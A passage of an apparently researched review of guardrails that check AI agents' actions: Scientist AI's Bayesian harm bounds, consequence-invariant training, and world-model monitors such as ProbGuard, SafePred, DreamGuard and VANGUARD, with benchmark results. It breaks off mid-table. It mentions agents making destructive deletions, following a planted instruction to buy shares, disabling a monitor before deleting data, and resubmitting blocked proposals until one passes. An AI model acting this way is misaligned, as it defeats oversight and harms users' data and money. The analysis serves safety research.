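*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would be non-agentic, meaning it has no goals and doesn't choose its answers for their effects. When another AI system proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probabilities of various harms, and a gate would allow or block the action depending on how much risk people are willing to accept.

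A predictor with no task to finish should be free of the motivated reasoning that researchers suspected in Mythos 5.

Even an honest prediction can change the outcome, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

They also argue that more computing power would make the system safer. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. That would reduce calculation errors, but it wouldn't supply missing facts. However much computation it used, a checking model couldn't have worked out what the PocketOS token gave access to if neither its data nor the request contained any evidence about that.

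### How an average can hide the right theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out the mathematics of such a gate in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* In the paper, a theory gives a probability for every possible observation and for harm from any action in any situation. The predictor keeps many theories and gives each a weight, whereas a learned simulator of consequences usually uses only one.

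Theory *i* starts with a prior weight P(*i*), and the observations *Z* change it by Bayes' rule:

P(*i* | *Z*) = P(*i*) × P*ᵢ*(*Z*) / Σ*ⱼ* P(*j*) × P*ⱼ*(*Z*)

Here P*ᵢ*(*Z*) is the probability that theory *i* assigns to the predictor's observations. The result is called the posterior weight. A theory gains weight when it predicted the observations better than the other theories.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent wants to delete a storage volume, and the predictor starts with three equally weighted theories about it. The evidence then fits the first theory six times as well as the third, and the second theory three times as well as the third.

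| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The volume holds only test data | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| It holds live data, with a recent copy elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| It holds live data, with no recent copy | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.081. A gate with a limit of 0.1 would allow the deletion. But if the no-copy theory is true, the real probability of harm is 0.6, six times the limit.

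If the weights are right, the average is accurate, and about 8% of deletions in situations like this would cause harm. An operator might accept that rate. But the average is not an upper bound on the risk in cases where the no-copy theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority could outvote that member, so the safest policy is to follow whichever member predicts the most harm. With enough members, though, at least one will predict disaster from any action, so the committee has to exclude theories that fit the evidence too poorly.

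### The plausible set and its guarantee

To decide which theories to keep, the method sorts them by posterior weight, largest first. The *n*th theory belongs to the plausible set if

P(*iₙ* | *Z*) ≥ α × [P(*i₁* | *Z*) + … + P(*iₙ* | *Z*)]

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. A theory stays in the set if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ahead of it. The cautious estimate is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives.

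In the example, the combined weight of all three theories is 1, so the no-copy theory stays in the set only if its weight of 0.1 is at least α.

| Method | Estimate | Gate with a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.081 | Allows |
| Plausible set, α = 0.2 | 0.05 | Allows |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | 0.6 | Blocks |

With α at 0.2, the "cautious" estimate is lower than the average, because it ignores the no-copy theory completely.

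Proposition 4.5 of the paper states when the estimate is safe. Let *i*\* be the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the operator accepts. If α < δP(*i*\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the plausible set

for every action at every point in time. The proof takes four steps:

1. Consider the inverse of the true theory's weight, 1/P(*i*\* | *Z*). Some observations fit a wrong theory better than the true one, but they are too rare to raise this inverse on average.
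2. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average seldom becomes very large. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight therefore never falls below δP(*i*\*), which is larger than α.
4. The combined weight of all theories is at most 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α is in the plausible set. The true theory is then in the set, and the highest estimate there can't be lower than its own.

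In the example, each theory had a prior weight of 1/3. For α = 0.05, δ has to be above 0.05 ÷ (1/3) = 0.15, so the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 85%. For α = 0.2, that probability falls to just under 40%. For the guarantee to hold with 99% probability, α would have to be below 0.0033, and a theory with 1/300 of the total weight could then block an action.

The 85% applies to the whole run, however many actions the agent takes. The proof also holds when observations depend on each other, as they do for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

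For independent observations, the gate can use a simpler bound. It finds the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. Here the products are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.06, so the gate uses the no-copy theory's 0.6 and blocks the deletion. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this estimate will be at least as high as the true probability, but their theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed.

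A panel in which any reviewer can veto an action works much like the plausible set, and its caution also leads to false alarms.

### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the bound on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chose one of ten options, called arms. Each arm had ten visible features that were either on or off. A hidden list determined which features added to the payout, and random noise changed each payout. The agent started with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists and updated the weights after every payout.

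If a payout exceeded a set level, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Episodes without an explosion ended after 25 choices, or earlier if the guardrail rejected every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared several guardrails at different limits.

| Guardrail | Result |
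|---|---|
| Knows the true list | Almost no explosions at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average over all lists | No explosions at strict limits, frequent ones at looser limits |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few explosions, but it blocked almost everything and earned little |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | It rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |

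Even a guardrail given the true probability of harm was unsafe with a limit of 0.1 per action, because small risks add up. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. An operator who wants at most a 1% chance of harm over 10,000 actions would need a limit of about one in a million per action.

The cautious estimate had no clear advantage over the average at middling values of α. Each list had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a guarantee only when α is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee only when α is below 0.00005. The guardrail rejected nearly every action when α was very close to 0, so the estimate was probably too cautious to be useful at these values.

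In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no blocking and no explosions. At larger values of α, the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low, so most of the overestimates came from safer actions. The overall rate doesn't show this failure, so a useful test has to report results for dangerous actions separately.

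The bandit was also an unusually easy case, with the truth among a small number of theories and weights that a computer could calculate.

### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

Scientist AI would have to estimate these probabilities with a trained model, and training might produce a model that hides danger to bring about some outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right kind of training makes this very unlikely.

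The first step is to prepare the data. Measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something somebody said. If an agent writes that a deletion will affect only staging, the record shows that the agent wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. That could help keep an agent's notes from misleading the checking model.

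The second step is a rule that the researchers call consequence-invariance. Nothing in training may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. In their example of the danger, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the predictor's announced forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could use its forecasts to steer the number towards a target.

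The formal version of the rule requires training to treat futures alike if they were equally likely beforehand. For the moving number, a predictor that fully obeys this symmetry has to give mirror-image forecasts on the two sides of zero. If it forecasts a 70% chance of moving up at −5, it has to forecast a 30% chance of moving up at +5. It therefore can't steer the number towards +10 from both sides, but it can still steer it towards zero.

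The predictor still learns to forecast the consequences of actions, including harmful ones. If people later observe what its answers led to, they may add those observations to the data for a new training run, but they may not use them to adjust the current one.

The gate is a separate program, and it does take consequences into account. For a harmful event *H* and a situation *c*, it calculates

increase = logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, release) − logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, withhold)

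where *Q* is the predictor's probability and logit turns it into log-odds. A decrease counts as zero. The gate withholds an answer if the increase reaches a threshold. To check an agent's action, an operator would compare it with a safe default, such as doing nothing. If doing nothing is also risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis.

Log-odds are very sensitive to changes in small probabilities. They rise by 2.3 when an action raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, but by only 0.4 when an action raises it from 40% to 50%. A gate that blocks any action raising the log-odds by more than 1 would stop the first action and allow the second, even though the second adds about eleven times as much expected harm. Such a gate may suit catastrophes that are very unlikely without the action, but it would be a poor rule for everyday mistakes.

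This gate also reverts to averaging over theories. In the deletion example, an accurate *Q* would put the risk of deleting the volume at 0.081, so only a strict threshold would block the action.

### What the 2026 theorem covers

The theorem concerns dangerous predictors, defined as those that would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use, even behind the gate. The comparison is with a system that never answers. The result is

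P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialized predictors were grouped by their score on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. Training can multiply that share by at most *C*. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If *C* is also a billion, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

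The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly in practice. They expect *C* to be small because training has no signal favouring dangerous predictors.

The argument for a small *R* is that large harms need many coordinated errors. In a hypothetical example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

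The researchers offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a neural network, though, one false generalization could cause thousands of errors at once. For example, a predictor might wrongly treat a certain kind of reassurance as harmless for every user. The paper's appendix describes a related problem: dangerous predictors may be much more common if the training objective barely penalizes the harmful errors. As a test, the researchers propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

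The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It covers harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause unless that prediction is very far off. The PocketOS deletion needed only one wrong approval, and such an approval would probably have resulted from missing information.

The definition of danger also uses the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would derive from the training data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that misses it can still count as safe. The theorem would therefore give some protection against a checking model that deceives people, but it doesn't show that an honest model can predict an accident.

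Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't guarantee a limit on the total risk. Suppose 100 actions each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, far below a threshold of 1. If the increases add up, a 0.1% risk becomes about 13%. Bengio and colleagues treat limiting the total risk as an extra condition that a developer must check or assume.

### When every theory is wrong

Both mathematical papers assume that the true theory is among the predictor's candidate theories. The 2024 paper includes an example in which it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate theories are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. When there have been ten more tails than heads, the 30% theory has 99.98% of the weight. If heads stands for harm and α is 0.05, the plausible set contains only that theory, so the cautious estimate of harm is 30% when the true probability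 is 50%. More data won't fix the error, because a fair coin will repeatedly reach leads this large for both heads and tails.

The 2026 paper tries to avoid this by allowing any theory that someone could write in words, mathematics or code, with more prior weight on shorter descriptions. This makes it more plausible that the true theory is included, but it would make the 2024 guarantee useless. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior weight, a theory that takes 100 bits starts with a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 99% guarantee would then need α below 8 × 10⁻³³. α would have to be smaller still for an accurate account of a company's computer systems, which would surely take far more than 100 bits.

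With α that small, the plausible set would include very strange theories. Observations can rule out many of them, but they can't rule out a theory that fits everything seen so far and predicts that the next deletion will cause disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem in the 2024 paper. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to give the predictor evidence about which actions are safe. Such demonstrations would be scarce for unusual actions.

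### Deciding what counts as harm

Someone also has to define *H*. The method in the 2024 paper works with any yes-or-no event, but it needs data that contain information about harm, and the paper leaves collecting that data to later work. In the 2026 paper, designers describe the event in ordinary language, and the predictor spreads its probability over different readings of it.

Whether an action counts as harmful can depend on how *H* is defined. The PocketOS deletion would have counted if *H* had been "a business loses its current records for a day", but not if it had been "permanent loss of customer data", because Railway restored the data. A yes-or-no event also ignores severity, so losing one row might count the same as losing a whole database. An operator would need several events with different severity thresholds to distinguish them.

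Bengio and colleagues say it is very difficult to choose a definition of *H*, and that one strong enough to hold up against a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because only the gate uses *H* and training never pushes the predictor to avoid it. But an acting agent that revises each blocked proposal until one passes may still find the loopholes.

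### What happened and what got recorded

A predictor that learns about harm from records may end up predicting the records instead of the harm. This is part of the wider problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model's answers reflect what it has learned about the world, including things that don't appear directly in its data. In the simulated kitchen that Lu and colleagues built, for example, a predictor trained only on error messages would never learn about contaminated food.

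Suppose one theory defines harm as the loss of data, and another defines it as an alert from the monitor. While the monitor works, both theories predict the same observations, so evidence doesn't change their relative weights. If an agent disables the monitor and then deletes the data, no alert appears, and the alert theory tends to gain weight even though it is wrong about harm.

The plausible set offers a partial answer. Suppose the data-loss theory has a weight of 0.1 and gives a 0.9 probability of harm from this plan, while the alert theory has a weight of 0.9 and gives a probability of 0. The weighted average is 0.09, so a gate with a limit of 0.1 would allow the plan. With α at 0.05, the estimate is 0.9 and the gate blocks the plan. Bengio and colleagues show that for small enough α, the set very probably keeps both theories until the recording system first fails. A gate could therefore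 try to stop the first act of tampering, but the result no longer applies once tampering succeeds.

The 2026 paper relies mainly on language. When someone makes a claim, the predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true, and an auditor can read the statements it used to explain its answer. Reasons that don't support the conclusion should lower the predictor's training score. The paper acknowledges that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may encode beliefs it can't put into words.

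Another weakness of Bengio and colleagues' method is that it treats direct measurements as true. A broken monitor could put a false fact into the data, and separating facts from claims would not help. For such cases, they recommend checks on data quality and more cautious answers.

### Approximate answers

Nobody can calculate exact weights for all the theories that might describe a real computer system. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them, but they note that finding the plausible theories is much harder than estimating their weights. In the deletion example, a search that missed the no-copy theory would return 0.05 instead of 0.6.

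Using the mathematics therefore still requires thinking of the failure. Because a full theory may be too large to work with, the 2024 paper suggests using partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. This is close to a premortem, and a poor list of stories would affect the estimate in the same way as a poor search.

Errors in the estimate matter more when an agent can try again. Suppose the gate wrongly passes one harmful proposal in 1,000. If an agent submits 1,000 harmful variants and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. An agent that learns where the predictor fails would need fewer attempts. The 2024 paper leaves this as an open problem, and the 2026 paper excludes deliberate attacks on the predictor from its argument.

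Asking an existing language model for a probability of harm doesn't provide either guarantee. The 2024 bound needs the weights of the theories, and the 2026 theorem applies to a predictor trained in a particular way. The overconfidence that Kaddour's group found is also a reason to doubt that such estimates are good substitutes.

### Progress towards a working system

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organization in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will initially monitor other companies' models and block actions whose estimated risk is too high. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes the immediate goal as a guardrail for existing models.

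The project began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July, LawZero (2026) reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. According to Soltys (2026), the money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

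Important parts of the design were still unfinished in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the program that separates facts from claims, but they do not give a completed algorithm. Their design calls for training the predictor from the start on data prepared this way. They suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on such data could provide early evidence about the approach. Neither mathematical paper tests a guardrail on a language-model agent.

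## Systems that simulate an action's consequences first

While LawZero develops Scientist AI, several research groups have built smaller systems that predict the consequences of an agent's next action. These systems already work with existing agents, though most offer no mathematical guarantee of safety.

### Hazards that the action doesn't show

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that does two jobs on one computer. It first sets up software that calculates lighting for video games and needs an older graphics driver. Later it plans to install a newer driver to train an AI model. The installation command is ordinary and would run without an error, but the new driver would break the lighting software. To notice this, a checking model has to predict the computer's state after the update and compare it with what the earlier job needs.

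On a phone, an action may be just a tap on one point of the screen, which reveals little about its consequences. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classified 150 high-risk phone tasks and found that the instruction itself was dangerous in only 14, such as a request to send a death threat. In the other 136, the instruction looked harmless and the danger came from something the agent encountered during the task. In one case, the agent opened a photo app and found a post telling it to buy 100 shares.

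A world model handles such cases in two steps:

predicted state = *W*(current state, proposed action)

risk = *J*(predicted state)

In these systems, *W* predicts the state that an action would lead to, and *J* judges whether that state is safe. Either can fail while the other works. Yu and colleagues compared the vision model Qwen3-VL with a version that other researchers had trained to predict phone screens but not to judge safety. After the training, the model's accuracy at predicting screens rose from 70% to 71%, but the share of risky runs it caught fell from 64% to 51%.

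Errors also build up over longer forecasts. If each step is right nine times out of ten, independently of the others, a six-step forecast is entirely right only 53% of the time. The systems below deal with this in different ways, the simplest by tracking very few facts about the world.

### A table of transition probabilities

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, describes the world using a short list of yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and a domain expert marks some states as unsafe.

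The system then learns from past runs how often the robot moves from one state to another:

P(*j* | *i*) = (*nᵢⱼ* + 1) / (*nᵢ* + *kᵢ*)

where *nᵢⱼ* is the number of observed moves from state *i* to state *j*, *nᵢ* is the number of all moves out of *i*, and *kᵢ* is the number of states that could follow *i*. Adding 1 to each count keeps possible but unobserved moves from getting a probability of zero. If the robot has left a state 184 times and never gone to one of its four possible successors, that move still gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%.

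The risk in any state follows from the risks in the states that can come next:

risk(*i*) = Σ*ⱼ* P(*j* | *i*) × risk(*j*)

An unsafe state has a risk of 1, and a state in which the run has ended safely has a risk of 0. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.2 to a state from which harm follows half the time, and otherwise to a state from which harm follows 1% of the time. The risk is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108

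so the chance of staying safe is 0.892. In one of Wang and Wei's examples, the system intervenes when that chance falls below 0.9, so it would intervene here too.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the 0.2 probability. If that number came from two bad moves in ten, the true probability could easily be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and the risk from about 2% to 28%. Wang and Wei prove that with enough past runs, the calculated probability is very likely to be close to the true one, but they used only 30 runs for each driving scenario, far fewer than the guarantee needs. The proof also assumes that the listed facts include everything that affects the next move.

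ProbGuard's table records what the agent usually does in each state but not the specific action it proposes, so two very different proposals made in the same state get the same risk score. That makes ProbGuard better suited to detecting a gradual rise in risk during a run than to judging one unusual command.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on seven scenarios in a driving simulator, where the driver was conventional software, not a language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with less than a second's notice in three scenarios. With stricter thresholds, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead. REDriver, an older monitor, gave no advance warning in several scenarios at its looser settings, but at its strictest setting it matched ProbGuard in two.

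In simulated homes, warnings from a monitor reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in an agent built on the 2024 model GPT-4o mini, but the agent completed only 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. Stopping the agent outright reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks.

In both domains, the table came from the same simulator the researchers used to test it. A new domain needs a new list of facts, which took 200 to 250 lines of code in these two cases. For PocketOS, someone would have had to add "this volume also holds the backups" to the list before the accident.

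### Forecasts in words

A language model can write a forecast without a list of states. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, an agent changes the computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The project works, but system services that relied on the old version break, and fixing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

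For each proposed action, the predictor receives the task, a text description of the screen, up to seven recent steps, the agent's current plan and a set of safety rules. Another language model extracts these rules from policy documents and merges duplicates. The researchers also add a general rule that every action must serve the task. The predictor then writes:

- what will change on the screen straight after the action
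- how the action will affect the rest of the task, including any change that can't be undone
- which safety rules the action would break, and why
- what the agent should do instead, if it would break any.

The model describes the later effects in general terms instead of predicting a series of screens. Chen and colleagues chose this because they consider step-by-step forecasts unreliable when an attacker or a change in the environment can interfere at any point.

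A fixed formula turns the broken rules into a risk score, and the gate allows the action if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the agent gets the advice, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts. In one test, the predictor predicted that an agent would type a placeholder password into an administrator command, where it could end up in logs or scripts. After the warning, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person.

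The agent was GPT-4o and the predictor was Qwen3-Max. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks, and WASP consists of web tasks with planted instructions. HarmonyGuard is an earlier system that checks actions against rules without forecasting their consequences.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: obeyed rules | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: obeyed rules | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
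| Safety instructions only | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

These are good results, but they give little evidence that SafePred foresees delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as involving long-term risk. The agent already obeyed the rules on 41 of these without a guardrail, and SafePred raised this to 44. Plain safety instructions also raised it to 44, but the agent completed only one task. It completed about 11 with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail. (The paper reports a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but that repeats SafePred's overall score, and the paper's other figures imply 25%.) Most of the improvement came on tasks with immediate risks.

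Chen and colleagues found that SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps in recordings from WASP and classified 90.6% of all steps correctly. An OpenAI safety classifier that makes no forecasts wrongly flagged 2.5% of the safe steps and classified 89.4% of all steps correctly. Forecasting also increased the average time for an OS-Harm task from 79 to 233 seconds.

The main version needed no special training, but the researchers took its safety rules from the papers that introduced each benchmark, which helped it on the tests. They also trained a small version on about 1,500 forecasts that larger models made for OS-Harm tasks. They then tested this version on OS-Harm itself, where the agent obeyed the rules in 94% of tasks.

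SafePred did much worse in a comparison by Lin and colleagues, who developed the rival system DreamGuard. On SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which risk builds up over several steps, SafePred caught 37% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 44% of the safe ones. A developer's test of a competitor deserves some suspicion, but this one suggests that SafePred's low false alarm rate depends on having suitable rules. Chen and colleagues themselves report that vague rules lead to wrong forecasts.

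SeerGuard extends this approach by screening the user's instruction before the agent starts and by predicting an action's consequences from a screenshot instead of a text description. If it classifies the instruction or a later action as unsafe, it ends the task. Yu and colleagues trained it on 148,000 examples. Recordings of risky phone use are scarce, so a language model wrote some of the examples, describing safe and unsafe actions in 100 popular apps.

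The researchers tested it on 250 phone tasks from another benchmark, MobileSafetyBench. The rates below follow from the combined scores they report.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed: alone → guarded | Low-risk tasks completed: alone → guarded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the dangerous completions, but it also made the GPT and Gemini agents fail about a quarter of the harmless tasks they would otherwise have finished. The training data may partly explain this. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, but clicking the checkout button is labeled unsafe because the payment is unauthorized. On a separate set of recorded phone runs, SeerGuard's model caught 79% of the unsafe runs but also flagged about 40% of the safe ones.

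SafeMCP also has a language model reason in advance about how the environment will respond to an action. According to its title, it adds a focus on limiting an agent's power. Lin and colleagues group it with SafePred and argue that such systems can take a lot of computation, because a language model has to write out its reasoning before each action.

### Forecasts in compressed numbers

DreamGuard avoids that extra computation by not writing out its forecast. A small language model first turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent network combines these with its summary of the run so far to predict what the summary will be after the action. Because the summary always has the same number of values, the calculation takes about the same time at step 100 as at step 2.

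Training has two stages. The network first learns to predict the numerical form of the next observation. Then it learns two kinds of risk from runs in which each step has a label for whether it is hazardous. One score estimates whether the proposed action would cause harm immediately. The other estimates whether the run is heading towards harm, and its training target is

target = exp(−(*d* − 1) / 1.5)

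for a step that comes *d* steps before the hazard, up to three steps. The target is 1 for the step just before the hazard, 0.51 for the one before that and 0.26 for the one before that. Earlier steps get a target of 0, as do all steps in safe runs.

A single early sign is weak evidence, so DreamGuard averages the second score over time in two ways, one with a long memory and one that covers only the latest steps. It then combines the three numbers:

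*S* = 1 − (1 − *w₁p₁*)(1 − *w₂p₂*)(1 − *w₃p₃*)

where *p₁* is the immediate risk, *p₂* and *p₃* are the two averages, and the *w*s are weights. If all the weights are 1 and the scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, *S* is 0.79. Several moderate signs together can therefore stop an action that none of them would stop alone. The gate blocks the action if the immediate risk reaches one threshold, holds it if *S* reaches another, and otherwise lets it pass.

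Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs. They take the highest score in each run and sort these scores from lowest to highest. With 99 safe runs and a tolerated false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th value. About 5% of new safe runs should then raise an alarm, but only if the new runs resemble the old ones.

The researchers trained the system and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift alone, then tested it on other SafetyDrift runs and on three other benchmarks. The table compares the system with the competing system that detected the most unsafe runs on each.

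| Benchmark | DreamGuard: caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | Rival: caught | Rival: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96% | 4% | 96% (TRACES) | 33% |
| AgentDojo | 77% | 29% | 77% (AgentDoG-1.5) | 20% |
| ASB | 74% | 14% | 54% (PolicyGuard) | 2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77% | 10% | 85% (PolicyGuard) | 33% |

DreamGuard's results are excellent on tests that resemble its training data and clearly worse on others. If 1% of runs were unsafe, about one in five of its alarms would be correct at its SafetyDrift detection and false alarm rates, but only about one in 40 at its AgentDojo rates. All the detection and false alarm rates on SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test set was very small and that DreamGuard's 4% false alarm rate there came from a single false alarm.

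On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96% of the unsafe runs, by an average of 3.6 steps. Training gave a positive target only within three steps of a hazard, so some warnings must have come at steps that the training labels would have counted as harmless. The network may partly have learned to recognize dangerous kinds of task rather than to foresee specific hazards. On ASSE-Security, it stepped in early in only 35% of the unsafe runs.

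The best evidence that predicting the next state helps comes from comparing DreamGuard with a version that scores the current state instead. Prediction mainly reduced false alarms. On ASSE-Security, the version without it caught 76% of the unsafe runs, nearly as many as the full system, but had a false alarm rate of 25%, compared with 10% for the full system.

Lin and colleagues also ran 100 cases live with GPT-5.1 as the agent and imitation tools. Without a guardrail, the agent handled 9 of 48 unsafe cases safely and completed 49 of 52 harmless tasks. With DreamGuard, it handled 35 unsafe cases safely and completed 47 harmless tasks. With TS-Guard, the trained checker that Mou and colleagues built without a world model, it handled 32 safely and also completed 47 harmless tasks. The three-case difference between DreamGuard and TS-Guard is too small to show that DreamGuard's forecast helped.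 With SafePred, the agent handled 20 unsafe cases safely and completed only 35 harmless tasks.

DreamGuard has a clearer advantage in speed, averaging 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took more than 7 seconds on every benchmark. DreamGuard could therefore check every action, with a slower model reviewing the doubtful ones. DreamGuard itself can't suggest an alternative action.

### Training the forecast and the judgement together

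In DreamGuard, the safety labels shape the predictions as well as the risk scores. JANUS does something similar with forecasts that people can read. Xiong and colleagues train one model, VANGUARD, to summarize what the agent is likely to do next and what will follow, in three to six sentences without any verdict. They also train it to label the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, based on this summary, the user's instruction and the run so far.

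All the training runs are simulated. Several language models create a task and the tools for it, another acts as the agent, and another generates what each tool returns. A reviewing model discards unsuitable runs. GPT-5.5 then picks points at which to cut each run in two, labels the first part and summarizes the second. This produced 75,180 examples, of which 34,100 are safe. The dataset includes malicious users and planted instructions, but also honest mistakes, such as an agent sending an email when the user only wanted a draft. These mistakes make the dataset closer to the PocketOS accident than the attacks used to train TS-Guard are.

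During training, the model writes eight summaries for each example and makes eight judgements from each summary. A summary's reward is

reward = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × usefulness

Similarity measures how well the summary agrees with what happened next. Usefulness is the average reward of the eight judgements, each of which earns 0.9 for the right label and 0.1 for the right format. Suppose a summary has a similarity of 0.6, all eight of its judgements have the right format, and six have the right label. Its usefulness is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.775, and the summary's reward is about 0.69.

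A reward for similarity alone could favour accurate forecasts about unimportant details. If the reward measured only usefulness, a summary could score highly by hinting at the right label, even if its forecast was wrong. In the tests, models trained with either reward alone let more harm through and stopped far more harmless tasks.

The gate blocks only actions labeled "unsafe", so "potentially unsafe" actions go ahead. Xiong and colleagues tested VANGUARD with Qwen3-32B as the agent. The table shows how often the attack succeeded or the agent behaved unsafely.

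| Benchmark | No guardrail | VANGUARD | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 5.4% | 6.2% (LlamaFirewall) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 6.8% | 10.2% (TS-Guard) |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 8.8% | 12.3% (Qwen3-8B) |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 7.5% | 32.3% (Qwen3-8B) |

The researchers trained VANGUARD from Qwen3-8B, so the last two rows also show what the training added. The gain is largest on LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents notice risks when planning long tasks.

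Xiong and colleagues used only one of their four benchmarks, AgentDojo, to measure how much VANGUARD hinders harmless work. The agent completed 68% of 97 harmless tasks both with VANGUARD and with no guardrail. The paper's headline gain of 5.1 percentage points is relative to the average of the other guardrails. Without such figures for the other three benchmarks, we can't tell how much of VANGUARD's success there came from blocking too many actions.

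None of the training runs came from the four benchmarks, so this was a better test of unfamiliar cases than those of SafePred or ProbGuard. But Xiong and colleagues took several risk categories from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the kinds of danger were familiar even if the tasks were new. Weighting similarity and usefulness equally also gave the best balance of safety and completed tasks on three of the test benchmarks. Raising the weight on usefulness to 0.75 halved the rate of harm but reduced completion of harmless tasks from 68% to 46%. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

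They ran further tests on AgentDojo, AgentLAB and LPS-Bench to see what the forecast contributes. The harm rates are averages over the three benchmarks, and the completion rates are for AgentDojo only.

| Version | Harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
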